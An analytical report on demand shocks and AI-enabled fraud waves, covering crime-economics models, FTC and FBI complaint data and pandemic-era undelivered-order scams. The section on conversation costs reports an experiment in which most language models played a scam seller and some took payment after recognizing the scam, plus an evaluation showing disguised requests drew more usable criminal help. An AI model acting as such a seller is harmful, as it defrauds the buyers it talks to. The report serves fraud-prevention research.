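# Demand Shocks and Scarcity as Predictors of AI-Enabled Fraud Waves

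## Why a surge in demand might attract fraud

A demand shock is a sudden, large rise in the number of people who seek a good, a service or a payment. It can follow a new virus that makes people want face masks, the discovery that a diabetes drug causes weight loss, a hurricane that leaves many people in a county needing roofers and relief checks, or a legislature's decision to create a benefit and open applications the following week. Fraudsters often appear at the same time, selling masks that never ship or applying for the benefit in a stranger's name. A fraud wave is a rise in fraud on one theme to well above its earlier trend that lasts for weeks or months.

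If waves reliably follow shocks, then someone watching the shocks could see the waves coming. And if generative AI now lets a fraudster produce the fake shop, the phone voice or the pay stub in minutes, the waves may be getting bigger and arriving sooner. This line of thought is plausible, but it runs together three claims that need separate evidence:

1. Demand shocks raise fraud.
2. AI makes the rise larger or faster.
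3. Defenders can forecast the rise early enough to prevent losses.

Surges in demand could drive fraud every time without AI adding anything. The largest documented wave, the false claims on US pandemic benefits, came before generative AI was in wide use. It is therefore evidence about demand but not about AI-enabled fraud, meaning fraud in which generative AI does work that people did before. Even if surges in demand do lead to fraud, that may not be enough to forecast it. A pattern that looks obvious in hindsight is useless to a defender if losses start in the same week as the shock, or if most shocks pass without a wave and the warnings turn out to be false alarms.

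Surges in demand can attract fraud in different ways. In the typical case, goods are scarce, and people who can't get them at the usual price or through the usual channels try unusual ones, where a fake seller looks no stranger than a real one. A disaster also creates shortages, of contractors, hotel rooms and cash, but the demand is local and urgent, and a second group of people wants to donate. New public money can attract fraud even when nothing is scarce, because the government wants to pay it out quickly and may allow self-certification, which means granting the benefit on the applicant's word without checking documents first.

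The victim also differs between consumer scams, in which a fraudster tricks a person into paying or giving up data, and program fraud, in which a public program pays a false claim. One shock can produce both. In the autumn of 2020, while pandemic aid was flowing, scammers were emailing people about relief funds in the name of the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, according to the FTC's law enforcement newsletter, *Network News* (2020). A person who has lost $300 usually finds out and may complain, but a program may not discover that it has paid a false claim for months, if ever, so the two kinds of fraud leave very different traces.

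### When crime pays

The economic case for expecting fraud to follow demand starts with Gary Becker's 1968 model of crime, in which a would-be offender compares what crime is likely to bring with what honest work pays. Draca, Koutmeridis and Machin (2019), in *The Changing Returns to Crime*, write the condition for committing a crime like this:

(1 − π)P − πS > W

A criminal has a probability π of getting caught and suffering a punishment S, and a probability 1 − π of succeeding and gaining P. Crime is more profitable than legal work if the average of these two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, is greater than the legal wage W.

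Taken alone, this is all or nothing: among identical people, either everyone steals or nobody does. Something has to choke off entry, the decision to start a given kind of crime or to switch to it from another. Draca and colleagues let the chance of getting caught rise with the amount of crime, π = kC, where C is the quantity of crime and k a positive constant. Their reasoning is that good opportunities run short, so each additional thief takes more risk than the last. People keep entering until the marginal thief does no better than he would in a legal job, which turns the inequality into an equation:

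(1 − kC)P − kCS = W

Collecting the terms in C gives P − W = kC(P + S), and therefore

C = (P − W) / [k(P + S)]

Suppose W = 100, S = 400 and k = 0.01. At a gain of 200, C is 100/6, or 16.7. At a gain of 300, C is 200/7, or 28.6. A 50% rise in the gain therefore produces 71% more crime.

Economists usually express this kind of response as an elasticity, the percentage change in crime for a 1% change in the gain. The slope of C with respect to P is (S + W)/[k(P + S)²]. Multiplying by P/C turns the slope into an elasticity:

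P(S + W) / [(P + S)(P − W)]

(The paper has a slip at this point. Its equation for a single good gives the slope and labels it the elasticity, leaving out the factor P/C. The empirical work survives intact, because both expressions are positive whenever crime pays at all, and the positive sign is the prediction that Draca and colleagues take to the data.)

With the same values of W, S and k, the formulas give:

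| Gain P | Crime C | Chance of getting caught | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 3.8 | 3.8% | 5.8 |
| 200 | 16.7 | 16.7% | 1.7 |
| 300 | 28.6 | 28.6% | 1.1 |
| 600 | 50.0 | 50.0% | 0.6 |

Crime increases most in response to higher gains when those gains are only slightly above the legal wage. A 1% increase in the gain then raises crime by nearly 6%, compared with about 0.5% when crime is already lucrative. If the same holds for fraud, a demand shock should cause the largest proportional increase in schemes that were barely worth running before it.

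If the legal wage falls from 100 to 50 while the gain stays at 200, C rises from 16.7 to 25 with no change in demand. This is one reason recessions make it harder to link fraud to demand. If starting up takes money, time or skill, that entry cost appears alongside W on the right-hand side, and cheap AI would lower it.

### Thieves and prices in London

Draca and colleagues checked whether criminals actually behave this way, using London police records of burglaries, thefts and robberies from January 2002 to December 2012. The Metropolitan Police code stolen property by type, so the researchers could count how many DVD players, for example, were stolen each month. They matched 44 kinds of consumer goods to the shop prices that the UK's statistics office collects for its inflation index, which gave them 132 months of thefts and prices for each good. They then tested whether thefts of a good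 rose when its price rose, after controlling for fixed differences between goods (a necklace is always easier to carry off than a washing machine), each good's seasonal pattern, and whatever affected all theft in London that month.

On average, a 10% higher price was associated with 3.5% more thefts, an elasticity of 0.35. About half of the response came in the same month as the price change, and most of it came within three months. Thieves took relatively more jewelry and bicycles as these became more expensive, while thefts of audio players, which became much cheaper, fell the most.

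Shop prices only roughly indicate what a thief can get for stolen goods, but for metals the researchers had the prices that scrap dealers pay. They also used world commodity prices to isolate price changes that had nothing to do with London. For example, a building boom in China can raise the price of copper without increasing the amount of copper there is to steal in London. The elasticity was about 1.5 for metals as a group and 1.8 for copper. Copper thefts grew by 26.7% a year over the period, while the scrap price grew by 14%.

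Victims may be more likely to report the loss of something valuable, in which case rising prices would increase recorded crime even if actual crime didn't change. The same concern applies to fraud. To check whether this explained their result, Draca and colleagues used the British Crime Survey, which asks around 40,000 people a year about crimes against them, whether or not they told the police. The elasticity was 0.42 for crimes that victims had reported and 0.52 for all crimes in the survey. The check is coarse, with only 21 kinds of goods and two periods, but it gives no sign that reporting habits created the pattern.

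Thieves were responding to prices that anyone could look up, which is encouraging for forecasting, but half of the response arrived within a month, which leaves little lead time. Draca and colleagues raise the idea that police could watch prices to anticipate theft, but leave it to future research and caution that prices may have changed by the time police respond. They also leave open whether a higher price increases total crime. Some of the new copper thieves may have been stealing something else the year before. Similarly, a crew that drops its lottery scam to sell fake masks adds to the count of mask scams without increasing the number of crews committing fraud.

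### Where the comparison with theft breaks down

The London study is good evidence that criminals follow the money, and fairly quickly. It contains no fraud, though, and the elasticity of 0.35 shouldn't travel. A thief's gain is roughly the resale value of what he takes. A scammer's gain is a product:

gain = people reached × share who pay × amount taken from each

A demand shock can increase a scam's take in three ways. More people search for the product, so more of them see the fake ad. A larger share of them pay, because ordinary shops are empty and they feel they can't wait. Each of them also pays more, because the going price has risen. Suppose a fake shop reaches 10,000 people, one in a thousand pays, and the average payment is $100. The take is $1,000. If a shock raises each factor by half, the take rises to $3,375. The take more than triples when the price rises by 50%, so an elasticity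 measured on prices alone could badly understate the effect of a demand shock on scams.

When a good runs short, it becomes more valuable, but there is less of it to steal. That shortage limits thieves but not scammers who never intend to ship anything, since they can sell the same nonexistent box of masks a thousand times.

For program fraud, the three factors are the number of claims filed, the share approved and the payment per approved claim. Self-certification raises the share approved. At least one part of the gain, the payment, is usually public before the first check goes out because the law or the program's rules specify it.

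The shakiest part of the analogy is the assumption that crowding makes crime riskier (π = kC). In a fraud wave the opposite could happen, since investigators can only handle so many cases. Suppose that they catch a fixed number of fraudsters, M, however many there are, so that π = M/C. Under Becker's condition, fraud is then more profitable than a legal job only when C is greater than M(P + S)/(P − W). With M = 2 and the same wage and punishment as before, the threshold is 12 fraudsters at a gain of 200 and 7 at a gain of 300. Above the threshold, each newcomer lowers the next one's chance of getting caught, and the rush continues until the victims or the money run out.

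This variation on the model isn't based on data, but it looks more like a wave than the smooth curve in the table does. It would also make waves harder to forecast, because a small difference in the gain could determine whether one starts.

Punishment is weak in consumer scams for a separate reason: many of the people running them are abroad. In *The Rising Scam Economy*, its March 2026 testimony to Congress, the FTC conceded that civil enforcement won't always deter people willing to commit crimes against Americans, and that international cases are difficult and expensive. If the expected punishment is close to zero, competition for victims probably keeps out more new scammers than fear of arrest does.

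### Counting fraud with Consumer Sentinel

The usual way to spot a wave of consumer scams in the United States is to count the reports in Consumer Sentinel, the FTC's database of consumer complaints about fraud, identity theft and related problems. People file reports with the FTC online or by phone, and outside sources, which numbered nearly 180 by March 2026, pass on complaints they receive. These sources include the Better Business Bureau and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The reports are unverified and don't come from a survey, according to the FTC's *Consumer Sentinel Network Data Book 2020* (2021). Twice a year, the FTC deletes reports more than five years old, so it has deleted or is deleting the individual records of the 2020 waves.

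The FTC told Congress that consumers filed 3 million fraud reports in 2025 and reported $15.9 billion in losses, up from 2.6 million reports and just over $12 billion in 2024. Investment scams accounted for about half of the reported losses, at $7.9 billion. Imposter scams, in which someone poses as a government office, a business or a relative, were the most common type, with over a million reports and $3.5 billion in losses.

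Reported losses have grown by nearly 430% since 2020, mostly because many more people report losing $100,000 or more. A demand-driven wave of small frauds could therefore produce many complaints but barely change the dollar total. If ten thousand people each lose $60 on masks that never arrive, they lose $600,000 in all, the same as six people who each put $100,000 into a fake investment. Losses can also rise without an increase in reports. In 2024, according to the FTC, reported losses rose by 25% while the number of fraud reports stayed flat, because the share of people reporting a fraud who said they had lost money rose from 27% to 38%.

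Most victims never appear in the Sentinel database. The FTC's annual report on older consumers (2025) relies on two studies of how many do. One used surveys and found that 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. The other took the names of affected customers from nine FTC court cases and looked for them in Sentinel. On average, 2.0% had filed a report in cases where the typical loss was under $1,000, and 6.7% in cases where it was higher. None of the nine cases had an average loss of $10,000 or more, although losses of that size account for most of the money lost.

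The FTC uses these rates to estimate total losses. It divides the $154 million that people reported in small losses in 2024 by 2.0%, and the $12.6 billion in larger losses by 6.7%, for a total of $195.9 billion. If it assumes instead that everybody who lost $10,000 or more filed a report, the total falls to $31.3 billion. The newest estimates are no more precise. People aged 60 and over reported $3 billion in losses in 2025, and the FTC estimates that the true cost was between $13.5 billion and $119.5 billion, according to *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting* (Novak, October 2026).

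Other agencies' data can't fill the gap. Bagdoyan (2026) told lawmakers in *Consumer Protection*, testimony for the Government Accountability Office (Congress's audit office), that the federal government has no common definition of a scam and no single estimate of how many occur. AARP, the advocacy group for older Americans, points out that the FTC's data overlap with the FBI's, so adding up the agencies' figures doesn't work either.

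A database that catches only one fraud in twenty can still show a wave, provided it catches the same share every month. But that share may well change during a shock, when news coverage and official warnings tell people what to look for and where to complain. Many reports also come from people who saw through the scam. About 74% of the fraud reports from older adults in 2024 mentioned no loss, so reports can rise because more people are spotting scams as well as because more people are losing money.

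The organizations that contribute reports to the database also change. Fraud reports rose 27%, from 1.72 million in 2019 to 2.18 million in 2020, but some of that increase may reflect new contributors rather than the pandemic. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center began contributing in 2020 and supplied 199,099 reports, while the FTC lists none from it for 2018 or 2019. If all of these were about fraud, excluding them reduces the rise to 15%. State agencies in Florida and Connecticut also joined in 2020, with far fewer reports.

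Then, on October 22, 2020, the FTC opened a new reporting website. Just before the launch, the FTC said the site and the new contributors were together becoming the largest expansion of consumer reporting data in Sentinel's history. Making it easier to complain increases the number of reports. The FTC cites two economists, Grosz and Raval, who found that a redesign of its reporting site increased them substantially. The new site opened too late to explain anything that happened in the spring of 2020, but it could inflate the counts for the last ten weeks of that year and any comparison between 2019 and 2021.

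Sentinel captures program fraud only indirectly, when someone learns that a stranger has applied for a benefit in their name and reports it. The FTC reported that identity theft reports about government documents or benefits rose from 23,213 in 2019 to 406,375 in 2020. Those reports came in through the agency's separate identity theft website, so neither the FBI joining Sentinel nor the new fraud site explains the seventeenfold increase. The increase is about as clear a signal as Sentinel provides, but it reflects only people who noticed and complained, and doesn't directly measure how much the programs paid out.

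AI use is even harder to identify in the database. In 2020 Sentinel sorted reports into 29 main categories based on what the fraudster offered or pretended to be, but none covered the tools the fraudster used. Victims often couldn't tell whether a person or a program wrote the message anyway. A rise in reports after a shock can therefore support the claim about demand, but not the claim about AI.

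The FTC's pool of data sources was still changing in 2025. It added 70 that year, including toll authorities, according to the winter issue of its *Consumer Sentinel Network News* (2026). By the previous autumn, it already had 44 sources for toll scams, covering 34 states (FTC, *Consumer Sentinel Network News*, 2025). Reports of government imposters rose 40% for the year, which the FTC (2026) attributed partly to text messages about unpaid tolls. Some of that increase surely reflects a real wave of texts, but some may come from toll agencies forwarding complaints they previously didn't share, and the published totals don't separate the two.

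Data sources also disappear. The spring 2026 issue of the FTC's *Consumer Sentinel Network News* announced that the National Center for Disaster Fraud, which had sent data for years, has closed and stopped contributing. If the count of disaster scams is low after the next big hurricane, that may be partly because the center's reports are missing.

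## What AI changes in the cost of fraud

A fraudster who wants to profit from a surge in demand has to choose a theme, make the material (such as a shop page or a fake profile), talk to the people who respond, produce any documents they ask for, and get the money out before a bank or the police can freeze it. AI makes talking to people far cheaper but does very little to reduce the cost of moving the money. Its effect on the cost of the other steps is somewhere in between.

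Fraudsters need almost no effort to choose a theme, with or without AI, because they can learn from the news what people are short of. They also rarely need a new story. According to *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios* (2026), once a story works, fraudsters can reuse it on other victims and in other regions with small changes, which keeps the cost of each new scam low.

Scam materials were fairly cheap even before generative AI. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) draws on interviews with 145 insiders from the compounds in Southeast Asia where crime syndicates run romance scams, largely with trafficked workers. One worker said that a copy of a fake investment site, including its source code, sold for a little over $200. If AI cut that price to zero, the saving would be tiny for a syndicate whose victims often lose tens of thousands of dollars, but it would be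 about a fifth of revenue for a fake shop that takes in $1,000.

### The price of a conversation

Many scams need somebody to answer the victim's questions, and that labor has traditionally limited how many people a scammer can cheat. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026) reports a November experiment at the security company F-Secure that tested whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots, would do this work. Squire chose a scam in which a seller on a site like Facebook Marketplace offers free patio furniture, asks for a delivery fee in advance, and never delivers. She gave ten off-the-shelf models a plain instruction to play the seller. The instruction never used the word "scam", and she did not try to trick the models past their safeguards.

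Each model also played four versions of the buyer, from credulous to guarded, with 30 conversations per version. The buyer paid in advance in 737 of the 1,200 conversations (61%). Grok refused every time and Muse often stopped to warn the buyer, but the other eight models played the seller in almost every conversation. Claude Opus, one of the eight, usually agreed to payment on delivery and collected in advance in only 25 of its 120 conversations. In 133 conversations across all the models, the seller recognized a possible scam and took the money anyway.

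The 61% is weak evidence of how often real people would pay. The buyers were models, and Squire had instructed them to want the furniture and told them they were in a simulation. Even so, the guarded buyer paid in only 21% of the conversations in which the seller played along, compared with 87–92% for the other three buyers.

The costs are more informative. Running both sides of all 1,200 conversations cost $18.12, or about 2.5 cents per payment and 1.5 cents per conversation. At that price, a scammer who asks for $35 covers the cost of talking if one conversation in 2,300 ends in a payment. If a person earning $2 an hour did the talking instead and spent ten minutes on each conversation, one in 105 would have to end in a payment. A scammer using the model could therefore break even at a payment rate about 20 times lower.

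Only a year earlier, this kind of arithmetic often came out the other way. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, analyzed when it pays to use models in cyberattacks, a different crime with a similar cost structure:

value = profit per exploit × number of people affected − cost of developing the attack

Attackers used to have to choose between hitting millions of people with the same crude attack and spending many hours tailoring one to a rich target. A model that tailored attacks cheaply would let them do both, but in 2025 models often cost too much. Searching half a million emails for passwords and other secrets cost $60 to $100 with a model and $1.50 with a standard tool. The model found about twice as many passwords, so the extra cost was worthwhile only if a password was worth more than about 40 cents. In another test, the researchers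 spent $270 checking 200 browser extensions and found three serious flaws, which they judged unlikely to be profitable.

They expected falling prices to change this. One small model was already more than 100 times cheaper than GPT-4 had been at launch, and better at finding passwords. They also pointed out that mistakes matter little to an attacker, since a 10% failure rate reduces the take by only 10%. Squire's results suggest that short scam conversations now earn much more than the model costs to run.

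Romance scams are harder to judge because the conversation lasts for weeks or months. Gressel and colleagues mapped one division in Myanmar, with about 300 staff, and found that 87% of them worked on first contact and building trust, mostly by following scripts in text chats. The paper bases its claim that most scam labor is ready for automation on this figure from a single division. In 34 interviews from late 2024 into 2025, every insider reported using ChatGPT daily, typically to polish or translate messages or to draft replies that a worker then pasted into the chat. None described a compound that had automated the whole trust-building stage. Insiders said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked labor was still cheaper than paying for access to the models.

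That obstacle may not last. At Squire's rate, a courtship a thousand times as long as the furniture chat would cost about $15. The actual cost could be several times higher because a model has to reprocess earlier messages as the conversation grows, but it would still be tiny compared with the loss.

A model might also be better than a human scammer at persuading victims. Gressel and colleagues had 22 volunteers chat for a week with two partners, a person and a model posing as a person. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The model persuaded 46% of the volunteers (roughly ten people) and the person persuaded 18% (roughly four). The small sample is one reason to be cautious about this result. Another is that the human partners were university recruits with six hours of training, whereas real scammers have months of practice. The partners also recommended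 different apps, a productivity app for the model and a puzzle for the person, so some of the gap may reflect which app the volunteers preferred.

### Advice and labor

A large evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, seems to contradict all this. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models for help with romance scams, identity theft and the impersonation of chief executives. Each test used 12 prompts that followed a crime from planning to expansion, for a total of 20,088 evaluations. Another model graded each answer for usability from 1 to 6. It gave 88.5% of answers a 1 or 2, meaning a refusal or generic information, and only 5.6% a 4 or more, meaning the material was ready to use. Models whose safeguards had been removed scored 4 or more 22.5% of the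 time.

The newest models in the evaluation date from 2025, and the researchers tried only simple ways around the safeguards. But the results probably differ mainly because the two experiments asked for different things. Mai and colleagues measured whether a model would advise or equip a criminal, whereas Squire had it do the talking. A compound that already has playbooks and scripts has little use for advice but does need labor, and a model that supplies it is asked only to negotiate a delivery fee. Mai and colleagues also found that disguising a request as legitimate work raised the average score by 0.86 points, which fits Squire's finding that an innocent-looking instruction was enough.

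The models in the UK evaluation did little to replace the skill needed to start committing fraud, while Squire's models saved time. Low scores on advice are therefore more reassuring about beginners than about experienced crews.

### What stays expensive

Squire's experiment started with the buyer's first message, but as she notes, a real scam also needs a listing, an account that survives the platform's moderation, and a way to move the money. These can easily cost more than the conversation. In the compounds, the identity used to set up a social media profile often cost $70 to $100. If the platform removes a $70 profile after 200 conversations (an invented number), the profile adds 35 cents to each, 23 times what Squire paid for the conversation itself.

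There is less evidence on forged documents. Mai and colleagues tested only text and left out document forgery, although it accounts for 30% of false applications for bank accounts in the UK data they cite. Image generators presumably make a fake pay stub cheaper to produce, but the saving depends on how the document is checked. Forging a document that only has to look right is much easier than forging one that has to match a record held by an employer or a bank. This matters more for program fraud than for a fake shop, which may never have to show a document.

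Scams still need people to extract and move the money. In the romance scams that Gressel and colleagues studied, junior workers handed victims over to senior specialists when it was time to extract large sums. These specialists, managers, money launderers and technical staff made up about 40 people, or 13% of the division they mapped. Insiders described their work as too important to risk automating. If AI handled the conversations for free, a syndicate would save the cost of keeping some 260 workers, but the number of victims wouldn't automatically multiply, because the specialists can only handle so many at a time.

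Small operators have less to lose from a failed attempt. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026) reports that the main criminal or semi-criminal use of generative AI in the online communities it covers was low-level fraud and get-rich-quick schemes. Each attempt earned very little and many markets quickly became saturated, so people used AI to make more attempts, often earning a few hundred dollars a week. Because these schemes are barely profitable, they should respond most to a change in costs.

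### Cheap entry and the size of a wave

The entry model from the previous section can show what lower costs do to a wave. If the gain has to cover an entry cost F as well as the legal wage W, the amount of crime becomes

C = (P − W − F) / [k(P + S)]

With the same values as before (W = 100, S = 400 and k = 0.01), the results are:

| Gain P | C when F = 50 | C when F = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 0 | 2.9 |
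| 200 | 8.3 | 15.8 |
| 300 | 21.4 | 27.9 |

Suppose a demand shock raises the gain from 200 to 300. Fraud grows to 2.6 times its earlier level if entry is expensive, but only 1.8 times if entry is cheap, because there was already more fraud before the shock. The absolute increase is also slightly smaller with cheap entry, at 12.0 instead of 13.1. Cheap entry therefore harms consumers by producing more fraud at all times, and in this example it also makes the wave harder to detect by looking for a break in the trend.

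Small shocks are more likely to create fraud when F is low. When F is 50, fraud is profitable only if the gain exceeds 150, so a shock that raises the gain from 100 to 120 has no effect. When F is 5, the threshold is 105, and the same shock creates some fraud where there was none. AI could therefore make big waves less distinct while adding many small ones, on themes that nobody previously thought worth exploiting.

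Nobody has measured a drop from 50 to 5, and the true drop may be much smaller. If accounts and money laundering make up 40 of the original 50, even free AI reduces F only to 40. In that case, C rises from 10.0 to 22.9 when the shock hits, close to the result with expensive entry.

The model also assumes that AI lowers only start-up costs. Talking to victims is a running cost that scammers incur with each new victim, so cheaper conversation raises the net gain P. AI can raise P further by letting scammers work in new languages or persuade a larger share of targets. However, a flood of cheap scams could make people warier and reduce the gain for all scammers, much as crowded markets reduce it for small operators.

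### Switching themes

The model's largest omission is how long adjustment takes, since it compares only fraud before a shock with fraud after everyone has adjusted. That time matters because shortages are temporary. In a six-week shortage, a crew that needs four weeks to prepare can sell for 14 days, while one that needs two days can sell for 40 and take nearly three times as much in total at the same daily gain. Faster preparation also brings the first losses almost four weeks sooner, which shortens the lead time between a warning sign and the losses it warns of.

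AI probably helps crews that are switching scams more than it helps people starting from nothing. A newcomer needs accounts, payment channels and some idea of how to avoid being caught. A crew that already runs a lottery scam has all of these, and needs only new text and pictures to offer scarce masks instead, which generative AI supplies. If so, part of an AI-assisted wave would be existing fraudsters switching to new opportunities faster, as some of London's copper thieves may have done.

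This argument is based on costs. None of these studies measured how quickly a crew changed themes, before or after generative AI, so it's impossible to say how many days of warning AI has taken away. Stories were already easy to reuse, so the gain in speed could be modest for a simple text message and much larger for a scam that needs long conversations in several languages.

### Looking for AI in the loss figures

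Total losses have risen sharply since chatbots became popular, but they were already rising before that. *The AI Deception Machine* (Winters, 2026), Senate committee testimony given in July 2026 for the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, compares AI to kerosene on a fire that was already burning. It cites losses reported to the FBI of $3.5 billion in 2019, $6.9 billion in 2021, $12.5 billion in 2023 and $20.87 billion in 2025. Losses grew by 97%, 81% and then 67% over these two-year periods. The dollar increases got larger each time, but percentage growth slowed, and it was fastest before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The totals would look much the same whether or not AI had added to the losses.

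Narrower data have the same problem. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026) analyzed scam messages that people had posted on Reddit and found that text-message scams that try to draw the victim into replying rose sharply between 2022 and 2023, just as chatbots became widely available. The timing suggests AI may have contributed, but the researchers couldn't tell which messages a model had written or estimate how much of the rise was due to AI.

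The only official US count of AI-related losses is in the *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. It lists 22,364 complaints with AI-related information and $893 million in losses. That is about 2% of the 1,008,597 complaints the center received (HSToday, *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*) and about 4% of all losses. People aged 60 and over accounted for $352 million of the AI-related losses, AARP reports. That is 39%, only slightly above their 37% share of all losses, so these figures don't suggest that AI-related fraud hits older people especially hard.

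A complaint counts as AI-related if the information in it refers to artificial intelligence. The victim provides the initial information, and FBI analysts review complaints "as appropriate" and add descriptive data such as the type of crime. The label therefore depends mostly on what the victim noticed or believed and chose to mention, and no one has to establish that a model wrote the messages or made the video.

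This can make the figure far too low. The FBI says that many victims don't realize how far AI may be involved. Investment scams labeled as involving AI cost people $632 million, out of more than $8 billion lost to all investment scams. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) argues that AI probably played a part in a larger share, because $7.28 billion of the losses came from a kind of cryptocurrency scam that the FBI associates with AI-generated media. If AI had a role in all of those cases, which is surely an overestimate, the figure for investment fraud would be more than 11 times as high.

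But the figure can also be too high. Winters describes scams that use AI as bait, in which the victim hands over money because an AI system will supposedly trade cryptocurrency at a huge profit. A complaint about such a scam mentions AI, so it can get the label even if a person wrote every word the victim read. This concern is significant because investment scams account for 71% of the losses with the AI label.

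Each complaint has exactly one crime type, but the FBI's breakdown of AI complaints by type covers only 13,496 complaints and $799 million in losses. The remaining 8,868 complaints and $95 million in losses are unaccounted for, and the FBI does not explain the gap beside the tables.

Adjusting for victims who never complain doesn't correct errors in the label. The Consumer Federation of America puts the true cost of AI-enabled fraud in 2025 at $6.3 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). That is about seven times the FBI's figure, roughly the same multiple as in the group's estimate for all online crime. Multiplying by seven makes any overcount or undercount caused by the label seven times as large.

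The 2025 report was also the first with a section on AI, so there is no earlier total to compare it with. Very little of the AI-related losses fell in the categories where fraud built on a demand shock would normally appear. Goods that never arrived (or that a buyer never paid for), fake charities and government imposters together account for 888 of the AI-related complaints and $11.3 million, or 1.3% of the AI-related losses. Part of the reason must be that AI use goes unreported, because a buyer whose box of masks never arrives has little reason to wonder whether AI wrote the product page.

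## Masks, sanitizer and puppies in spring 2020

The first months of the pandemic show what a demand shock can do without generative AI, as the release of ChatGPT was still more than two years away. Millions of people suddenly wanted masks and disinfectant, and shops ran out. In April and May 2020, Americans sent the FTC record numbers of complaints about online orders that never arrived. It is less clear how much of the rise came from scarce goods, or how much of it was fraud.

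The FTC's July 2020 analysis covers only complaints that people made directly to the agency. The FBI's arrival in Sentinel therefore can't have inflated the numbers. The analysis gives counts for only two individual weeks, but the monthly totals make it possible to fill in most of the rest:

| Period | Reports of undelivered orders | Average per week |
|---|---|---|
| All of 2019 | 38,701 | 742 |
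| December 2019 | 5,487 | 1,239 |
| Week of December 15, 2019 | 1,519 | 1,519 |
| Week of April 5, 2020 | 1,486 | 1,486 |
| Rest of April 2020 | 6,059 | 1,844 |
| May 2020 | 10,827 | 2,445 |

In early April, reports roughly matched the previous holiday peak, and they kept climbing. By May, the rate was more than three times the 2019 average.

Some of that increase would have happened anyway. Reports of undelivered orders had risen every year, from 9,435 in 2015 to 26,710 in 2018 and 38,701 in 2019. If they had grown by 45% in 2020, as they did in 2019, they would have averaged about 4,670 a month. April's total was 1.6 times that average, and May's was 2.3 times. Over the two months, people filed roughly 9,000 more reports than they would have at that rate of growth.

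### What people had ordered

When the FTC searched the complaints for product names, it found face masks most often, but in only 1,328 of 18,370 reports (about 7%). People also named sanitizer, toilet paper, thermometers and gloves, but the FTC published no counts for these. A keyword search misses anyone who wrote only that "my order" never came, so the true share for masks is probably higher. Even if it were three times as high, masks would account for less than half of the 9,000 extra reports.

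Other buyers were waiting for clothes, electronics and puppies. Clothes were hardly scarce, but people who would normally have bought them in a shop now had to order them online. Puppies are harder to classify because lockdown may have increased demand for them and also gave sellers a reason to take payment before the buyer had seen the dog. Some sellers then charged extra fees for supposed COVID regulations.

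The general move to online shopping could therefore explain much of the wave, and British data support this. *Empty Streets, Busy Internet* (Kemp, Buil-Gil and colleagues, 2021) compares monthly counts from Action Fraud, the UK's national reporting center, with a forecast based on the previous three years. Online shopping fraud was far above the forecast range from March to May 2020, then dropped but stayed above it in June and July. Ticket fraud, which usually rises in spring and summer, fell almost to zero.

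The collapse in ticket fraud is the best evidence in this episode that demand matters. Cinemas had closed and few people were flying, so there was hardly anyone to sell fake tickets to. If lost jobs had simply pushed more people into crime, those people would have had no obvious reason to avoid ticket fraud.

Johnson and Nikolovska (2022), in *The Effect of COVID-19 Restrictions on Routine Activities and Online Crime*, followed the same kind of data through three lockdowns, up to August 2021. Shopping fraud rose and fell with online sales, even after they controlled for the season, the long-term trend and whether a lockdown was in force. On average, shopping fraud was about twice as high during the pandemic as before, and online sales were 2.1 times as high, but this comparison is crude because both were already growing before 2020. The largest swings in sales and fraud came in the middle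 of the pandemic rather than in the first spring. If shortages of masks and sanitizer had been the main cause, the first wave should have stood out more.

Chen, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of COVID-19 lockdown on fraud in the UK*, also found that stricter restrictions were associated with larger increases in most online fraud. Evidence from Northern Ireland fits this pattern less well. In *Offline crime bounces back to pre-COVID levels, cyber stays high*, the estimated jump in online consumer fraud was small and not statistically significant at the first lockdown, but large at the third. Johnson and Nikolovska object that lockdown dates alone are a crude measure of what people were doing.

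The size of the losses also suggests that British victims were mostly trying to buy things other than masks. Action Fraud counted 16,352 victims of online shopping and auction fraud during the first lockdown, with losses of over £16 million (Fire Safety Matters, *Over £16 million lost to online shopping fraud during COVID-19 lockdown*, 2020). That is about £1,000 each, far more than most households would spend on masks, although a few very large losses could have raised the average.

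A rough calculation shows how the American increase might break down. British online sales grew 46.8% between February and April 2020. If American sales grew as much, and complaints about undelivered orders grew in proportion, the move online would account for about 4,400 of the 9,000 extra reports. Reports that named masks would account for another 1,300. The remaining 3,300 could have come from other scarce goods, mask orders that the keyword search missed, inexperienced online shoppers, or parcels that were simply late.

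### Late parcels and missing parcels

The FTC acknowledged that many honest sellers had supply problems, but said the reports were about orders that never showed up, "not just shipping delays". It relied only on what buyers said, and a buyer who complains after three weeks can't know whether the parcel will arrive a week later.

Some evidence suggests that shipping delays don't fully explain the increase. Undelivered orders made up 45% of all online shopping complaints in 2019, 49% in April 2020 and 57% in May. If slow shipping had caused the increase, the share might have fallen as late parcels arrived, though two months is a short time.

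The FTC's lawsuits show how hard it is to separate fraud from delay. Several of the sellers it sued over protective equipment were real businesses that had promised more than they could deliver. According to the FTC, American Screening had no reasonable basis for telling buyers that its products were in stock and would ship within 24 to 48 hours. The company did ship them, but much later than promised. A court ordered it to return almost $14.7 million to consumers, according to the appeals court's opinion (Arnold, 2024).

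Zaappaaz, a merchandise company in Texas, advertised same-day shipping of protective equipment but largely failed to provide it. A judge ordered the company and its owner to pay nearly $37.6 million, according to Law360's *Federal Trade Commission v. ZAAPPAAZ, LLC et al*. The trial court's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* put the injury to customers who never received their orders at $12.2 million, so most of the $37.6 million was presumably for late deliveries. An appeals court upheld the $12.2 million, according to Mealey's *Split 5th Circuit Affirms Award Of Over $12M In FTC Row* (2025).

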